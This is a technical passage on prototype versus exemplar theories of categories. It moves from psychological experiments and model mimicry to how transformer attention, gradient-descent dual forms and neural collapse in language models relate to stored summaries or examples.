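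Mimicry in the opposite direction would require a rule that recovers the exemplars from their mean. No such rule exists, because different sets of exemplars can have the same mean, as the earlier four-member category and the pair (1, 0) and (1, 2) do. Anderson notes that mimicry works in both directions only if each representation in either format has a single counterpart in the other, which is not the case here.

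An experimenter could use this by teaching one group the four-member category and showing another group each member of the pair twice, so that both groups see four items. With straight-line distance and c = 1, the exemplar model gives the unseen item (1, 1) a total similarity of 0.97 in the first group and 1.47 in the second. A bare prototype model gives it 1 in both. A reliable difference between the groups' ratings would therefore rule out the bare prototype model, if their training is otherwise the same. If the ratings are the same, both models remain possible.

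Behaviour can therefore refute a bare prototype but not an exemplar store whose process is unrestricted. This does not make exemplars more likely, because a theory that can accommodate any result gains little support from the one observed. Refuting a bare prototype also assumes that its process carries no information about the studied items. If a prototype theorist lets the sensitivity c depend on how widely the members were scattered, c becomes part of what the learner knows about the category, and the representation is no longer just a mean.

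Mimicry by exemplars also has a limit, because a learner who remembers only the last two of twenty examples cannot average all twenty. If people remember examples too poorly to produce the summary they use, that would be evidence against exemplars, but showing this requires assumptions about how memory works.

### What complete behaviour does fix

The theory of finite automata shows exactly how much can be learned from behaviour in a simple case. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of internal states. Each input moves it to its next state, and in the type that Edward Moore studied in 1956, the current state determines the output. The machine retains nothing from past inputs except its current state.

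Suppose two machines are each shown animals of size 1 or 3, one at a time. Both output "wait" until the second animal appears, then report the average size of the two and ignore any further animals. The list machine records the two sizes in order, while the total machine records only their sum.

| Sizes seen | State of the list machine | State of the total machine | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
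| none | empty | 0 | wait |
| 1 | (1) | 1 | wait |
| 3 | (3) | 3 | wait |
| 1, then 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| 1, then 3 | (1, 3) | 4 | 2 |
| 3, then 1 | (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| 3, then 3 | (3, 3) | 6 | 3 |

The list machine stores exemplars and computes a summary from them, while the total machine stores only a summary. The list machine has seven states and the total machine has six, but they give the same output after every possible series of inputs, so no experiment on their inputs and outputs can tell them apart.

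In the late 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a theorem that identifies the distinctions any machine with this behaviour must make. They considered machines that accept or reject strings of symbols, but the reasoning also applies to machines with several outputs. Two histories are equivalent if they lead to the same outputs now and after every possible continuation. Here, "1, then 3" and "3, then 1" are equivalent, but "1" and "3" are not. Both produce "wait", but a second animal of size 1 would lead to an average of 1 after "1" and 2 after "3". The smallest machine with this behaviour has one state for each group of equivalent histories. There are six groups in this example, so the total machine is as small as possible.

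Any other six-state machine with the same behaviour is the total machine with its states renamed. Its designer might replace the total 4 with a drawing of a small and a large animal, or with the sentence "there was one of each size". The outputs stay the same as long as every input still leads to the corresponding state. This renaming plays the same role as Anderson's f. Complete behaviour determines which histories a machine must distinguish and how further inputs affect them, but not the format in which it records them. It also does not show that a real system is the smallest possible one. The list machine records the order of the animals even though order never affects its output. With ten animals, it would need 1,024 states for the possible orders, while the total machine would need 11 for the possible totals.

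A new kind of question can reveal such extra information. If the tester can also ask which animal came first, the list machine has the information to answer, but the total machine cannot distinguish the two mixed orders. Any machine that answers correctly must distinguish them. The two machines were indistinguishable only because the original test included no questions about order.

All of this assumes that the tester knows the complete behaviour. If the number of states is unlimited, two machines could match for a thousand inputs and differ on the next. If both machines have at most n states, sequences of 2n − 1 inputs are long enough to reveal any difference. With seven states and two possible inputs, there are 8,192 sequences of the required 13 inputs. With fifty states, there are 2⁹⁹ sequences of 99 inputs, so a tester would have to choose a small sample. The tester also needs to restart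 the machine before each sequence. Nobody can return a person to the state they were in before they learned a category, but a tester can give a language model with fixed weights a fresh prompt as often as they like. This is one reason researchers have been able to base tests of language models on the Myhill–Nerode theorem.

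## What have experiments on people been able to decide?

Anderson's construction works only if the process can change freely. Psychologists who studied categories made progress by holding the process fixed. They gave a prototype model and an exemplar model the same distance measure, similarity function and choice rule, then checked which model predicted people's choices better. This comparison can favour one model over the other, but the result holds only for the process they assumed.

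Medin and Schaffer (1978) proposed the *context model* in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*. Nosofsky later extended this exemplar model into the generalized context model. Medin and Schaffer allowed that people may also have general knowledge about a category, but assumed that it does not influence how people classify items.

The model gives two items a similarity between 0 and 1 on each dimension and multiplies these values. A mannequin resembles a person in many ways, but if its similarity on the dimension of being alive is close to 0, the product is close to 0 too. The exponential rule also multiplies similarities when distance is the sum of the differences on each dimension, because exp(−c·(d₁ + d₂)) equals exp(−c·d₁) times exp(−c·d₂).

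When similarity is multiplied across features, an item with one close match and one distant match can have a higher total similarity than an item with two moderate matches. Suppose that each mismatched feature multiplies similarity by s = 0.2. An item that differs from one stored example in one feature and from another in three has a total similarity of 0.2 + 0.008, or 0.208. An item that differs from each example in two features has a total of 0.04 + 0.04, or 0.08, although the average number of differences is the same.

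### Nine items that separate the models

Medin and Schaffer's best-known design has nine training items, each described by four features that take the value 1 or 0. If the items are geometric shapes, the features could be colour (red or blue), shape (triangle or circle), size, and the number of shapes shown.

| Category A | Category B |
|---|---|
| A1: 1110 | B1: 1100 |
| A2: 1010 | B2: 0110 |
| A3: 1011 | B3: 0001 |
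| A4: 1101 | B4: 0000 |
| A5: 0111 | |

The value 1 is more common in category A on every dimension, so A's natural prototype is 1111, while B's is 0000. A1 differs from A's prototype in one feature and A2 differs in two. The two items differ only in the second feature, where A1 has the more typical value. A prototype model therefore cannot predict that A2 is easier than A1, whatever its attention weights.

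An exemplar model can predict higher accuracy for A2 than for A1. A2 is one feature away from two other members of A, A1 and A3, and from no member of B. A1 is one feature away from only one other member of A, but from two members of B. With s = 0.2 and γ = 1, the exemplar model predicts 76% accuracy for A1 and 92% for A2. The prototype model predicts 96% for A1 and 50% for A2.

Medin and Schaffer's participants found A2 easier to learn. Across four experiments with geometric forms and schematic faces, the context model consistently accounted for the data better than models that add up evidence from separate features, including the standard prototype model.

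The contrast between A1 and A2 is sometimes less clear. When Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley repeated the design with 227 people in 1994, participants put A1 in category A 77% of the time and A2 78% of the time. A prototype model that ignores the second feature predicts equal rates, so this pair alone could not distinguish the models, and researchers had to compare predictions for all 16 possible items.

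People also differed in ways that the averages did not show. There are 128 ways to sort the seven items that did not appear in training, but 27% of the participants sorted them in one of the two ways that result from using only the first feature or only the third. These participants may have learned a simple rule and memorised its exceptions, in which case they stored neither a prototype nor a full set of exemplars. Exemplar theorists later reproduced most of the individual patterns by letting attention weights differ between groups of people.

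### Categories with the same mean

The prototype model cannot do better than chance on some problems. Medin and Schaffer describe a task where the learner must go right if the stimuli are white and left if they are black. White, black, right and left each lead to a reward half the time, so none of them predicts the reward alone. This is an *exclusive-or* problem, in which the answer depends on how two features combine.

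If white and right have the value 1, and black and left have the value 0, the rewarded combinations are (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the unrewarded ones are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both categories have the mean (0.5, 0.5), so a prototype model gives each category a probability of 50% for every item, whatever the values of c, γ and the attention weights.

In the exemplar model, the item (1, 1) has a total similarity of 1 + s² to the rewarded category and 2s to the other. The first total is larger by (1 − s)², which is positive whenever s is below 1. With s = 0.2, the totals are 1.04 and 0.4, and the model is correct 72% of the time at γ = 1 and 95% at γ = 3.

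Storing the examples separately would not be enough without the multiplication. If similarity were the number of matching features, (1, 1) would score 2 + 0 = 2 against the rewarded pair and 1 + 1 = 2 against the other pair, another tie.

In a 1961 study by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins, people learned an exclusive-or division of eight items faster than a division in which each category had a clear prototype. This counts against the idea that people represent each category by a single mean, but it does not show that they stored all the items, since they could have learned a rule such as "black triangles and white squares".

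They could also have stored a richer summary. The textbook chapter *Theories* explains that psychologists usually interpret Rosch's view as a list of weighted features rather than a single best example. For dogs, "short hair" might have a high weight, "long hair" a lower one and "hairless" a very low one. Such a list contains information about variability that a mean lacks, but adding up the weights of separate features still cannot solve an exclusive-or problem. A learner who also counts pairs of features can solve it, because "white and right" becomes a feature with its own weight. Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth proposed a model like this in 1977. The chapter's objection is that the number of combinations grows very quickly. Someone who knows 25 properties of bears would have to track 300 pairs and 2,300 triplets.

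### The dispute over response scaling

Smith and Minda argued that Medin and Schaffer's nine-item design was unlike natural categories. According to Zubek and Kuncheva, more than 30 experiments had used it, even though it has few items, several of which are ambiguous, and is very hard to learn. In one 1981 study, only 36 of 96 participants classified every item correctly in even one of 32 passes. Because the average of a category's items is a poor guide to membership in this design, people have a good reason to memorise individual items.

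In 1998, Smith and Minda fitted prototype and exemplar models at successive stages of learning. The exemplar model did better from the start for small, poorly differentiated categories. For larger, more distinct categories, the prototype model had a strong early advantage that gradually disappeared. Smith and Minda suggested that people begin with prototypes and come to rely on exemplars as they see the same items repeatedly.

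Nosofsky and Safa Zaki replied in 2002 that this comparison confused what people had stored with how consistently they responded. Smith and Minda's exemplar model did not include the response-scaling parameter γ. In the prototype model γ is redundant, because raising c has the same effect, but in the exemplar model raising c also gives old items a larger advantage over equally typical new ones. If people respond consistently but show little advantage for old items, an exemplar model without γ will fit their responses poorly even if they did store exemplars.

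If an item is three times as similar to category A as to category B, raising γ from 1 to 3 increases the predicted share of "A" answers from 75% to 96%, although nothing in memory has changed. When Nosofsky and Zaki included γ, the exemplar model accounted for all of Smith and Minda's results. When they added new items to the test, it also predicted choices better than the prototype models did. This second result is stronger evidence, because an extra parameter can improve a model's fit to training items without improving its predictions for new ones.

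Smith and Minda answered that γ makes the exemplar model so flexible that it can imitate a prototype. The algebra gives this objection some support. Suppose that a category has two stored examples, with similarities s₁ and s₂ to a test item x. At γ = 2, the choice rule squares their total:

(s₁ + s₂)² = s₁² + s₂² + 2·s₁·s₂

Now suppose that similarity depends on squared distance, s = exp(−c·d²), a common variant for items that people easily confuse. The product in the last term is then

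s₁·s₂ = exp(−2c·d(x, m)²) · exp(−c·D²/2)

where m is the midpoint between the two examples and D is the distance between them. Only the first factor depends on the test item, and it measures similarity to the midpoint. The squared total is therefore exactly what a model without response scaling would produce if it had stored both examples and their average, and had a sensitivity of 2c. If the examples have sizes 1 and 3 and c = 0.25, the average, 2, counts 1.21 times as much as either example.

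No set of choices can distinguish a person who stores two examples and responds more consistently from one who stores both the examples and their average. In *On the Interaction Between Exemplar-Based Concepts and a Response Scaling Process*, Navarro therefore discusses the response-scaling parameter γ at three levels: as part of the decision, as part of category similarity, and as part of the structure of the representation.

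Researchers can use simulation to study a different question, whether γ lets the exemplar model imitate a prototype that stands alone. Navarro, Pitt and Myung (2004), in *Assessing the distinguishability of models and the informativeness of data*, describe a technique called *landscaping*. They generate artificial data from model A and fit model B to them, then repeat the procedure with the models swapped. If B fits A's data as well as A does, a good fit by B to real data is weak evidence for B. They demonstrate the technique on four models of how people forget.

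Myung and colleagues examined whether the prototype and exemplar models can mimic each other, using one experimental design from Smith and Minda and one from Nosofsky and Zaki. They found that γ can make the exemplar model more complex, meaning it can fit a wider range of results, but does not necessarily let it mimic the prototype model. They also found that the two models are highly distinguishable in either design when compared by *minimum description length*, a method that penalises a model for its flexibility as well as its errors. Smith and Minda were therefore right that γ adds flexibility, but their conclusion about mimicry does not follow from it.

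These experiments all used artificial categories. The 2008 study by Wouter Voorspoels and co-authors, which fitted typicality ratings for 12 everyday concepts, extended the comparison to words that people already knew. Exemplar models fitted better, and this result does not depend on γ because participants gave ratings instead of choosing between categories. But the "exemplars" of *bird* in such research are kinds of bird, such as robins and penguins. The better fit is therefore evidence against representing *bird* as a single point, though *robin* could still be a prototype that people formed from many individual robins.

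### Evidence from amnesia

If people categorise items by retrieving memories of individual items, damage to those memories should impair categorisation. Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire tested this prediction in 1993. People with amnesia and a comparison group looked at 40 distorted versions of one dot pattern. The experimenters then told them that the patterns belonged to a category and asked them whether new patterns belonged to it. The people with amnesia did about as well as the comparison group. In a separate task, both groups saw five patterns eight times each and later tried to recognise them. The people with amnesia did much worse on this task. Knowlton and Squire concluded that separate brain systems support category knowledge and memory for individual items.

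Nosofsky and Zaki (1998) showed that a single exemplar store could produce the same dissociation. They used Nosofsky's earlier recognition rule, in which a person recognises an item if its total similarity to the stored exemplars is high enough. They assumed that amnesia lowers the sensitivity c, making similar memories harder to tell apart. This impairs recognition more than categorisation, because recognition depends on distinguishing a studied item from a similar one, while categorisation needs only a rough resemblance to many studied patterns.

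An invented example shows how this can work. In the categorisation task, new members are at distance 2 from every studied pattern, while random patterns are at distance 3. In the recognition task, the five studied patterns are at distance 3 from one another, and so are new patterns from each of them. People say "yes" with probability S/(S + k), where S is an item's total similarity to the studied patterns and k is a threshold that makes people equally accurate on both kinds of item.

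| Sensitivity c | Correct categorisation | Correct recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 68% | 81% |
| 0.75 | 59% | 62% |

Halving c reduces recognition by 19 percentage points and categorisation by 9. A study with a small group of patients could easily detect the first loss and miss the second. Knowlton and Squire's patients scored slightly lower on categorisation, though not reliably. Nosofsky and Zaki also found a similar dissociation when they tested people with normal memory after a delay.

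A lower c cannot explain every case. In 1995, Squire and Knowlton reported on a patient, E.P., who categorised dot patterns normally but recognised them no better than chance. If c were low enough to abolish recognition, all patterns would seem equally similar to the stored ones, and categorisation would be at chance too.

E.P.'s categorisation may not have depended on the studied patterns. In 1999, Thomas Palmeri and Marci Flanery told students that some patterns had flashed on a screen too briefly for them to notice, although no patterns had appeared. The students still categorised the test patterns better than chance. The category members in the test resembled one another and the random patterns did not, so people could work out the category during the test. A normal score in this kind of test is therefore poor evidence for a prototype stored during the study phase, although the experiment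 does not prove that E.P. also learned the category during the test.

### Comparing the models with brain activity

Michael Mack, Alison Preston and Bradley Love (2013) turned to brain data because people's choices had not settled the question. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity, while people classified items from a category structure like Medin and Schaffer's. *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* summarises their results as showing that the two models fitted behaviour about equally well, but the exemplar model fitted the brain data better. The exemplar model's internal values matched activity in parts of the lateral occipital, prefrontal and parietal cortex, and no region matched the prototype model's values. Mack and colleagues concluded that people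 make category decisions from memories of individual items.

Caitlin Bowman and Dagmar Zeithamova obtained the opposite result in 2018. The prototype model fitted behaviour reliably better in 73% of their participants. Its values also matched activity in the anterior hippocampus and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobe that helps people combine related memories. Their category structure, stimuli and analysis differed from Mack's, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

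In a third experiment, reported in *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations*, Bowman, Takako Iwashita and Zeithamova tried to encourage both kinds of representation at once. Participants learned about two imaginary species of cartoon animal, Febbles and Badoons. The animals had eight features, each with two forms, and the two species' prototypes differed in all eight. Every training animal differed from its prototype in two features, which kept the categories coherent and so favoured prototypes. To encourage memory for single animals, the researchers showed each one with its name instead of having participants guess and receive feedback. Participants went through four cycles of study and testing, then took a longer final test.

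The researchers recruited 40 people and analysed 29. They excluded six for poor performance, head movement or failure to finish, and five because the predictors for the brain analysis were too closely correlated. For three of those five, the prototype and exemplar predictors correlated above .9, so even brain data could not have separated the models.

The remaining 29 participants showed signs of using both prototypes and exemplars. People were more accurate on animals closer to a prototype. In the tests during learning, they classified training animals correctly 83% of the time, against 77% for new animals equally far from the prototype. A prototype model does not predict this advantage, which was no longer reliable in the final test. In the first half of learning, the prototype and exemplar models fitted 66% of participants about equally well. In the final test, the prototype model fitted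 best for 66%. Smith and Minda described the opposite shift, from prototypes to exemplars, although early answers contain more guessing and so provide less evidence about either model.

These percentages may also depend on response scaling. *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, which fits the same two kinds of model to individual participants, estimates the sensitivity c and eight attention weights for each person, but not the response-scaling parameter γ. If people in such a study respond very consistently, the prototype model could fit better for the reason Nosofsky and Zaki gave in 2002. In *From cognitive abstraction to adaptive behavior*, a study of concept learning in autistic adolescents, a model counts as a person's dominant strategy only if it fits better than both its rival and chance, as estimated from 10,000 random shuffles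 of that person's answers. This check guards against fitting noise, but it cannot detect that one model lacks a parameter it needs.

In the brain data from the learning phase, Bowman and colleagues found that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the anterior hippocampus followed the prototype model's values. The inferior frontal gyrus and the lateral parietal cortex, which other studies link to keeping similar memories distinct, followed the exemplar model's values.

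The evidence for exemplars was clearer than the evidence for prototypes, because the exemplar model did significantly better than the prototype model in the two exemplar regions. In the supposed prototype regions, the prototype model's advantage was not significant during learning. It became significant in the anterior hippocampus in the final test, when the exemplar signals elsewhere had disappeared. The researchers had not expected those signals to disappear and offered several possible explanations, such as the lack of further study sessions to refresh memories of individual animals.

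### From a model's numbers to a brain signal

Reading these scans as evidence about representations requires assumptions beyond those of the behavioural models. Bowman and colleagues first estimated each person's parameters from their choices. They then calculated each test animal's similarity to everything the model had stored, regardless of category, and looked for brain regions whose signal rose and fell with this value.

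This procedure assumes that the parameters that best describe a person's choices also describe the comparison in their brain, and that a closer match to memory produces a proportionally stronger signal. A region might instead respond to how easy or familiar an animal seems. Animals near the prototype are easier to classify, so such a region could appear to follow the prototype model even if it doesn't store a prototype. Mack and colleagues compared the models with patterns of activity across many locations, so they did not have to assume that a closer match produces a stronger overall signal. They still had to assume that these patterns vary with the model's similarity values.

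In Anderson's terms, the researchers have a new kind of output to predict, but they have also added a step to the process, from representation to blood flow. The differences between regions are harder to explain away than a single better fit, because a general effect of difficulty would not obviously make one model fit some regions better and the other model fit others. Bowman and colleagues also found these differences in roughly the regions that the two earlier studies had identified separately.

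Zeithamova later joined a group of researchers who set out to decide whether people generalise from summaries formed in advance or from separate memories combined when needed. Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021), in *How do we generalize?*, report that the group came to largely agree that both accounts are probably valid. They warn against assuming that a correct judgement about something new reflects one particular mechanism. They also describe how one kind of representation can turn into the other. When a person combines several memories to answer a question, the result can return to the hippocampus as input and be stored as a new, generalised memory. Answering a question could therefore turn a computed summary into a stored prototype. The repeated tests in Bowman's experiment may have helped in this way to create the prototypes that the final test detected.

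## What would count as a stored prototype or an exemplar in a language model?

Psychologists have to use choices and brain signals to infer what people store. A researcher with a language model's files can read every number in them, but still has to decide which numbers would count as a prototype or an exemplar. The answer differs between in-context information, which lasts only while the model processes the prompt, and in-weights information, which is stored in parameters that every training example may have changed slightly.

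### Categories described in the prompt

Most language models are *transformers*, networks built around attention. When a transformer processes a token, it computes a list of numbers called a *query* and takes its inner product with another list, the *key*, at each earlier token. A function called *softmax* turns the results into shares that sum to 1:

share(i) = exp(q·k(i)) / Σ exp(q·k(j)), over all tokens j

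Each earlier token also has a third list, its *value*. Attention adds up the values in proportion to their shares.

Take the earlier prompt that labels imaginary animals "dax" or "not dax" and asks about a new animal x. In the simplest case each example takes up one token, with a key that describes the animal and a value that gives its label. If all the descriptions have length 1 and the query and keys are multiples of them, then q·k(i) = β·(x·x(i)) for some constant β. The squared distance between two such descriptions is 2 − 2(x·x(i)), so

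exp(β·(x·x(i))) = exp(β) · exp(−(β/2)·d(x, x(i))²)

The factor exp(β) is the same for every example, so it cancels out of the shares. The other factor is the exemplar model's similarity, with squared distance and sensitivity c = β/2. The "dax" examples therefore receive a total share of S(dax) / (S(dax) + S(not dax)), which is the exemplar model's choice rule with γ = 1. In this simple case, the keys and values are an exemplar store.

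For example, let the new animal's inner products with two "dax" examples be 0.9 and 0.2, and with two "not dax" examples 0.6 each. At β = 5, attention gives "dax" a share of 70%, because the one close match outweighs the other three examples combined. Theorists often study a simpler version, *linear attention*, which adds up the inner products themselves. It gives "dax" 1.1 and "not dax" 1.2, so it favours "not dax". The sum of the inner products with a set of examples equals the inner product with their mean, multiplied by the number of examples. Linear attention therefore behaves exactly like a prototype model, even though it compares the new animal with every example.

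Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, describe the same calculation as a form of learning. *Gradient descent*, the standard way to train a network, changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the network's error. They consider a simple classifier whose weights start at zero. After one step of gradient descent on n labelled examples, it gives class A the score

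score(A) = (η/n) · Σ k(x(i), x), over all examples i of class A

where η is the step size and k is a similarity function, or *kernel*. If k falls off exponentially with squared distance, the sum is the exemplar model's S(A). They prove that softmax attention can carry out such a step, with a step size that adapts to the prompt and the query. "The model learned a classifier from the examples" and "the model compared the new item with the examples" can therefore describe the same calculation.

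They also trained small transformers to see whether this solution would develop. Each prompt contained 100 labelled points from five classes, and each point belonged to the class whose hidden centre was nearest. They drew new centres for every prompt, so the weights could not already contain them. Across 512 prompts, the trained softmax model gave almost the same probabilities as the gradient step. It also did better than a linear model, which did poorly on classes that occupied small, dense regions. Most of the softmax models found similar examples and copied their labels, but some attended to the most distant examples and ruled out their labels. Those models still used individual examples, but in a way the standard exemplar model does not describe.

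The classes in this task had true prototypes, the hidden centres, but the networks solved the task by comparing examples. This may be because each network had one layer, and so no earlier step in which to average the examples before the query used them.

A network with many layers does have such steps. Language models process text from left to right, so activations at tokens before the question cannot depend on the question. If the activations at one of those tokens summarise the "dax" examples, and the model uses that summary to answer later questions without returning to the examples, the summary is a stored prototype for as long as the prompt lasts. If the model combines the examples only at the question, the result is a computed summary.

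The mathematics of attention does not by itself distinguish a prototype from exemplars. *Brewing Knowledge in Context* (Li, Liu and Li, 2025) starts from an earlier proof that softmax attention matches one gradient step on an imaginary "reference model". That proof treats the question's tokens as the reference model's starting weights and the examples as the training that updates them. Li and colleagues swap the roles, so that the examples supply the starting weights, a kind of summary, and the question's tokens update them. Both versions add the same two terms, so the output is the same. Even in the swapped version, the starting weights include a scale factor that depends on the latest query, so they are not completely fixed before the query arrives. The swap redescribes the examples but does not identify a summary that the model has formed.

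### Categories learned in training

The same double description applies to what a model learns in training. Most of a transformer's weights belong to *linear layers*, each of which multiplies its input x by a table of weights W. At training step t, gradient descent adds a product of two lists to this table:

W(t) = W(t−1) + e(t)·x(t)ᵀ

Here x(t) is the layer's input at that step, and e(t) is the error signal, the change in the layer's output that would reduce the error, scaled by the step size. The superscript ᵀ means that the product is a table, with one entry for every pair of numbers from the two lists. Adding up all the steps from the starting weights W₀ gives

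W = W₀ + Σ e(t)·x(t)ᵀ

and multiplying both sides by a new input x gives

Wx = W₀x + Σ e(t)·(x(t)·x)

The left-hand side is a fixed table of weights. The right-hand side compares the new input with every training input, and each comparison determines how much of the corresponding error signal to add. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, call the right-hand side the *dual form* and trace its mathematics to a 1964 paper by Aizerman and colleagues.

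A layer with two inputs, one output and starting weights of zero is enough to check the equation. The error signal is half the difference between the target and the output. The first training input is (1, 0) with target 1. The output is 0, so the error signal is 0.5 and the weights become (0.5, 0). The second input is (1, 1), also with target 1. The output is 0.5, so the error signal is 0.25 and the weights become (0.75, 0.25). For a new input (2, 1), the weights give 1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, and the dual form gives 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.75.

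The two sides are equal for the same reason that a stored mean and stored members give the same inner products. But in the weights here, the first training input counts twice as much as the second because the layer made a larger error on it. The weights are therefore not the mean of the training inputs, which is (1, 0.5).

The "exemplars" in the dual form also differ slightly from what a psychologist means by the word. In deeper layers, x(t) is a list that the earlier layers computed from the training text, using the weights they had at the time. A sentence that appears three times in training contributes three entries to the sum. The equation also assumes plain gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with variants such as Adam, which rescales the update to each weight separately, so the sum needs modification.

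Irie and colleagues recorded every layer input while they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. After 3,000 updates on batches of 128 images, each layer's dual form had 384,000 entries. For each test image, they compared its layer inputs with the recorded ones and added up the scores by class. In the last layer, the class with the largest total matched the network's answer about 85% of the time when that answer was correct and 60% of the time when it was wrong. These totals leave out the error signals, so they show which training images resemble the test image inside the network but only part of how those images affect the answer.

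They did the same with a small recurrent language model, an older type of network, trained on Wikipedia articles. For a test phrase about a warship's "principal" role, the closest training passages described the "main", "secondary" and "primary" weapons of other warships. A similarly structured sentence about the singer Nina Simone was not among them.

Irie and colleagues remark that nothing is "forgotten" in the dual form. In another experiment, they trained a network on digits and then on pictures of clothes, and its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. The dual form still contained every digit entry, but the clothing entries interfered. The network labelled one clear "1" as 3, apparently because label 3 also stood for dresses. Ignoring the clothing entries would restore the earlier accuracy, but this amounts to undoing the second round of training and requires a record of that round.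 Training normally discards the inputs and error signals and keeps only W, so nobody can apply this analysis to a finished model.

### Can single items be separated?

A useful criterion for calling a layer an exemplar store is *separate addressability*: whether a researcher can read, remove or alter one item without changing the others. Removing an item should have the same effect as if the model had never received it. An equation that lists the layer's training inputs, such as the dual form, is not enough, because every linear layer with a dual form would then be an exemplar store, including one whose weights were proportional to a mean.

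The one-layer attention model passes this test. A researcher can read an example's key and value, change its label from "dax" to "not dax", or block attention to it. After blocking, the remaining attention shares are exactly those the model would have computed without the example. In a larger model, other tokens may already carry information from the example before the model processes the question, so blocking attention from the question to the example may remove only part of its influence. Deleting the example from the prompt is a different test because it acts before the model can form any summary. Deletion would also change a stored average, so a change in behaviour does not show which kind of representation the model has.

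The small linear layer fails this test. Its final weights, (0.75, 0.25), could have come from a single training input (3, 1) with target 0.5, so nobody can recover the two original items from them. Someone with a complete training record could subtract the first item's contribution, leaving weights of (0.25, 0.25) and an output of 0.75 for the input (2, 1). But if the layer had trained only on the second item, its error on that item would have been larger, the weights would be (0.5, 0.5), and the output would be 1.5. Subtracting an item's contribution therefore doesn't recover the weights the layer would have had without training on that item.

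The result would be different if the two inputs were at right angles, with an inner product of zero. Each would then leave the other's error signal unchanged. Presenting one would retrieve only its own contribution, and a researcher who knew that input could remove its contribution without changing the response to the other. A layer that takes 800 numbers as input, as two of the three layers in the digit network did, can have at most 800 inputs that are all at right angles to each other, far fewer than the 384,000 entries. The same layer could therefore keep a few distinctive items separable and blend the rest. A language model might likewise store an unusual sentence as an exemplar and blend thousands of ordinary ones into a prototype.

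A stored prototype would be a single state that exists before the question is asked and that the language model uses for many members of the category. Changing that state should shift the language model's responses to all of those members in the way a prototype model predicts. Items that blend together do not necessarily form a prototype. Some systems, such as Ashby and Rosedahl's network, contain neither a prototype nor separable exemplars, even if an exemplar model fits their behaviour.

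The criterion depends partly on the researcher's tools. A better method may separate items that nobody can separate today, so a successful separation is stronger evidence than a failed one. The small linear layer is an exception. Different training histories lead to exactly the same weights, so no tool could recover the missing information.

### When the members of a class merge

Training can also make the distinction between prototypes and exemplars disappear by moving all members of a class to the same point. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named this *neural collapse* in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They kept training networks long after the networks classified every training item correctly, and found that the last-layer activations for each class converged on the class mean. In full neural collapse, the class means are also equally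 far apart, the output weights for each class line up with its mean, and the network chooses the class with the nearest mean.

If all n members of class A lie at their mean m, the exemplar model's total similarity becomes

S(A) = n · exp(−c·d(x, m))

When all n members of a class have the same last-layer activations, the exemplar model's summed similarity is the prototype model's similarity multiplied by n. If the classes are also equally large, the two models make the same predictions at every value of c, even for new items that do not lie at a class mean. Nobody can tell the members apart from their last-layer activations, though activations in earlier layers may still differ between members. If the output weights line up with the class means, they act as stored prototypes.

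Real networks don't always reach this state. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that an image classifier's activations did not collapse on test images, and that in some settings more collapse on training data went with worse test performance. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* describes collapse as reducing each class to a single "prototype" point, and concludes that neither deep networks nor the visual cortex support the collapse hypothesis.

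In a language model, the classes are usually the possible next tokens, not categories such as *bird*. The members of the class "dog" are all the contexts that "dog" follows. Wu and Papyan (2024) point out in *Linguistic Collapse* that language modelling meets none of the usual conditions for collapse. There are far more tokens than dimensions, some tokens are much more common than others, and training rarely continues until the error is close to zero. The same context can also be followed by different tokens. More than half of the children's stories in their data begin "Once upon a time", but a comma follows in only three-quarters of those.

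They nevertheless found that language models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters moved partly towards collapse. In larger models, the representations of contexts with the same next token varied less by their measure, and the model's prediction more often matched the token with the nearest mean. The output weights did not line up with the class means as the models grew. The final step of the larger models therefore behaved more like a prototype classifier, but its weights were not copies of the prototypes.

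The fall in variability may partly come from how it is measured. Wu and Papyan divide the variance within classes by the fourth power of the distance between class means. If every activation became ten times larger, the variance would grow by a factor of 100 and the divisor by 10,000, so the measure would fall to a hundredth of its value even though the clusters kept the same shape. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that a measure of this kind created a false scaling trend in an earlier version of that work.

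Abrahao instead measured shares of the total variance in 14 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. These shares do not depend on the size of the activations. In 13 of the models, differences between contexts with the same next token accounted for 79–91% of the variance, and differences between broad groups of tokens accounted for 4–12%. In the exception, GPT-2 XL, the shares were 69% and 28%. Full collapse would therefore remove most of the variation in these activations. The shares had no consistent relation to model size.

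Abrahao also proves that some collapse is impossible when context matters. For a category of two tokens, a and b, the spread D of the activations (their average squared distance from their mean) satisfies

D ≥ 16·p·(1 − p)·I / R²

where p is the average probability of a within the category, I is the information that context provides about which token to choose, and R is a limit on the difference between the two tokens' output weights. If half the contexts make a 90% likely and the other half make it 10% likely, then p = 0.5, I is about 0.37, and D must be at least 1.47/R². If context never affects the choice, I is 0 and the activations can all merge.

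The theorem rules out the contexts for a and b collapsing to a single point, but each token's contexts could still collapse to that token's own mean, so the theorem alone does not explain the 79–91%. In Abrahao's measurements, the spread between token means rose with I but the total variance did not, which is consistent with this limit.

Structure can also change during training. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained transformers on artificial languages with inputs such as a dark red small circle and labels such as "red circle". Early in training, a red circle's activations were closer to those of other red things and other circles. With enough capacity and training time, this structure faded, and every label became about equally distant from every other. A tester could therefore find graded similarity between categories at one stage and little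 of it later. Real language models seem to follow a different path. In Abrahao's data from the Pythia models, the share of variance between groups of tokens rose early, then fell, then partly recovered in four of six model sizes.

### The two meanings of *bank*

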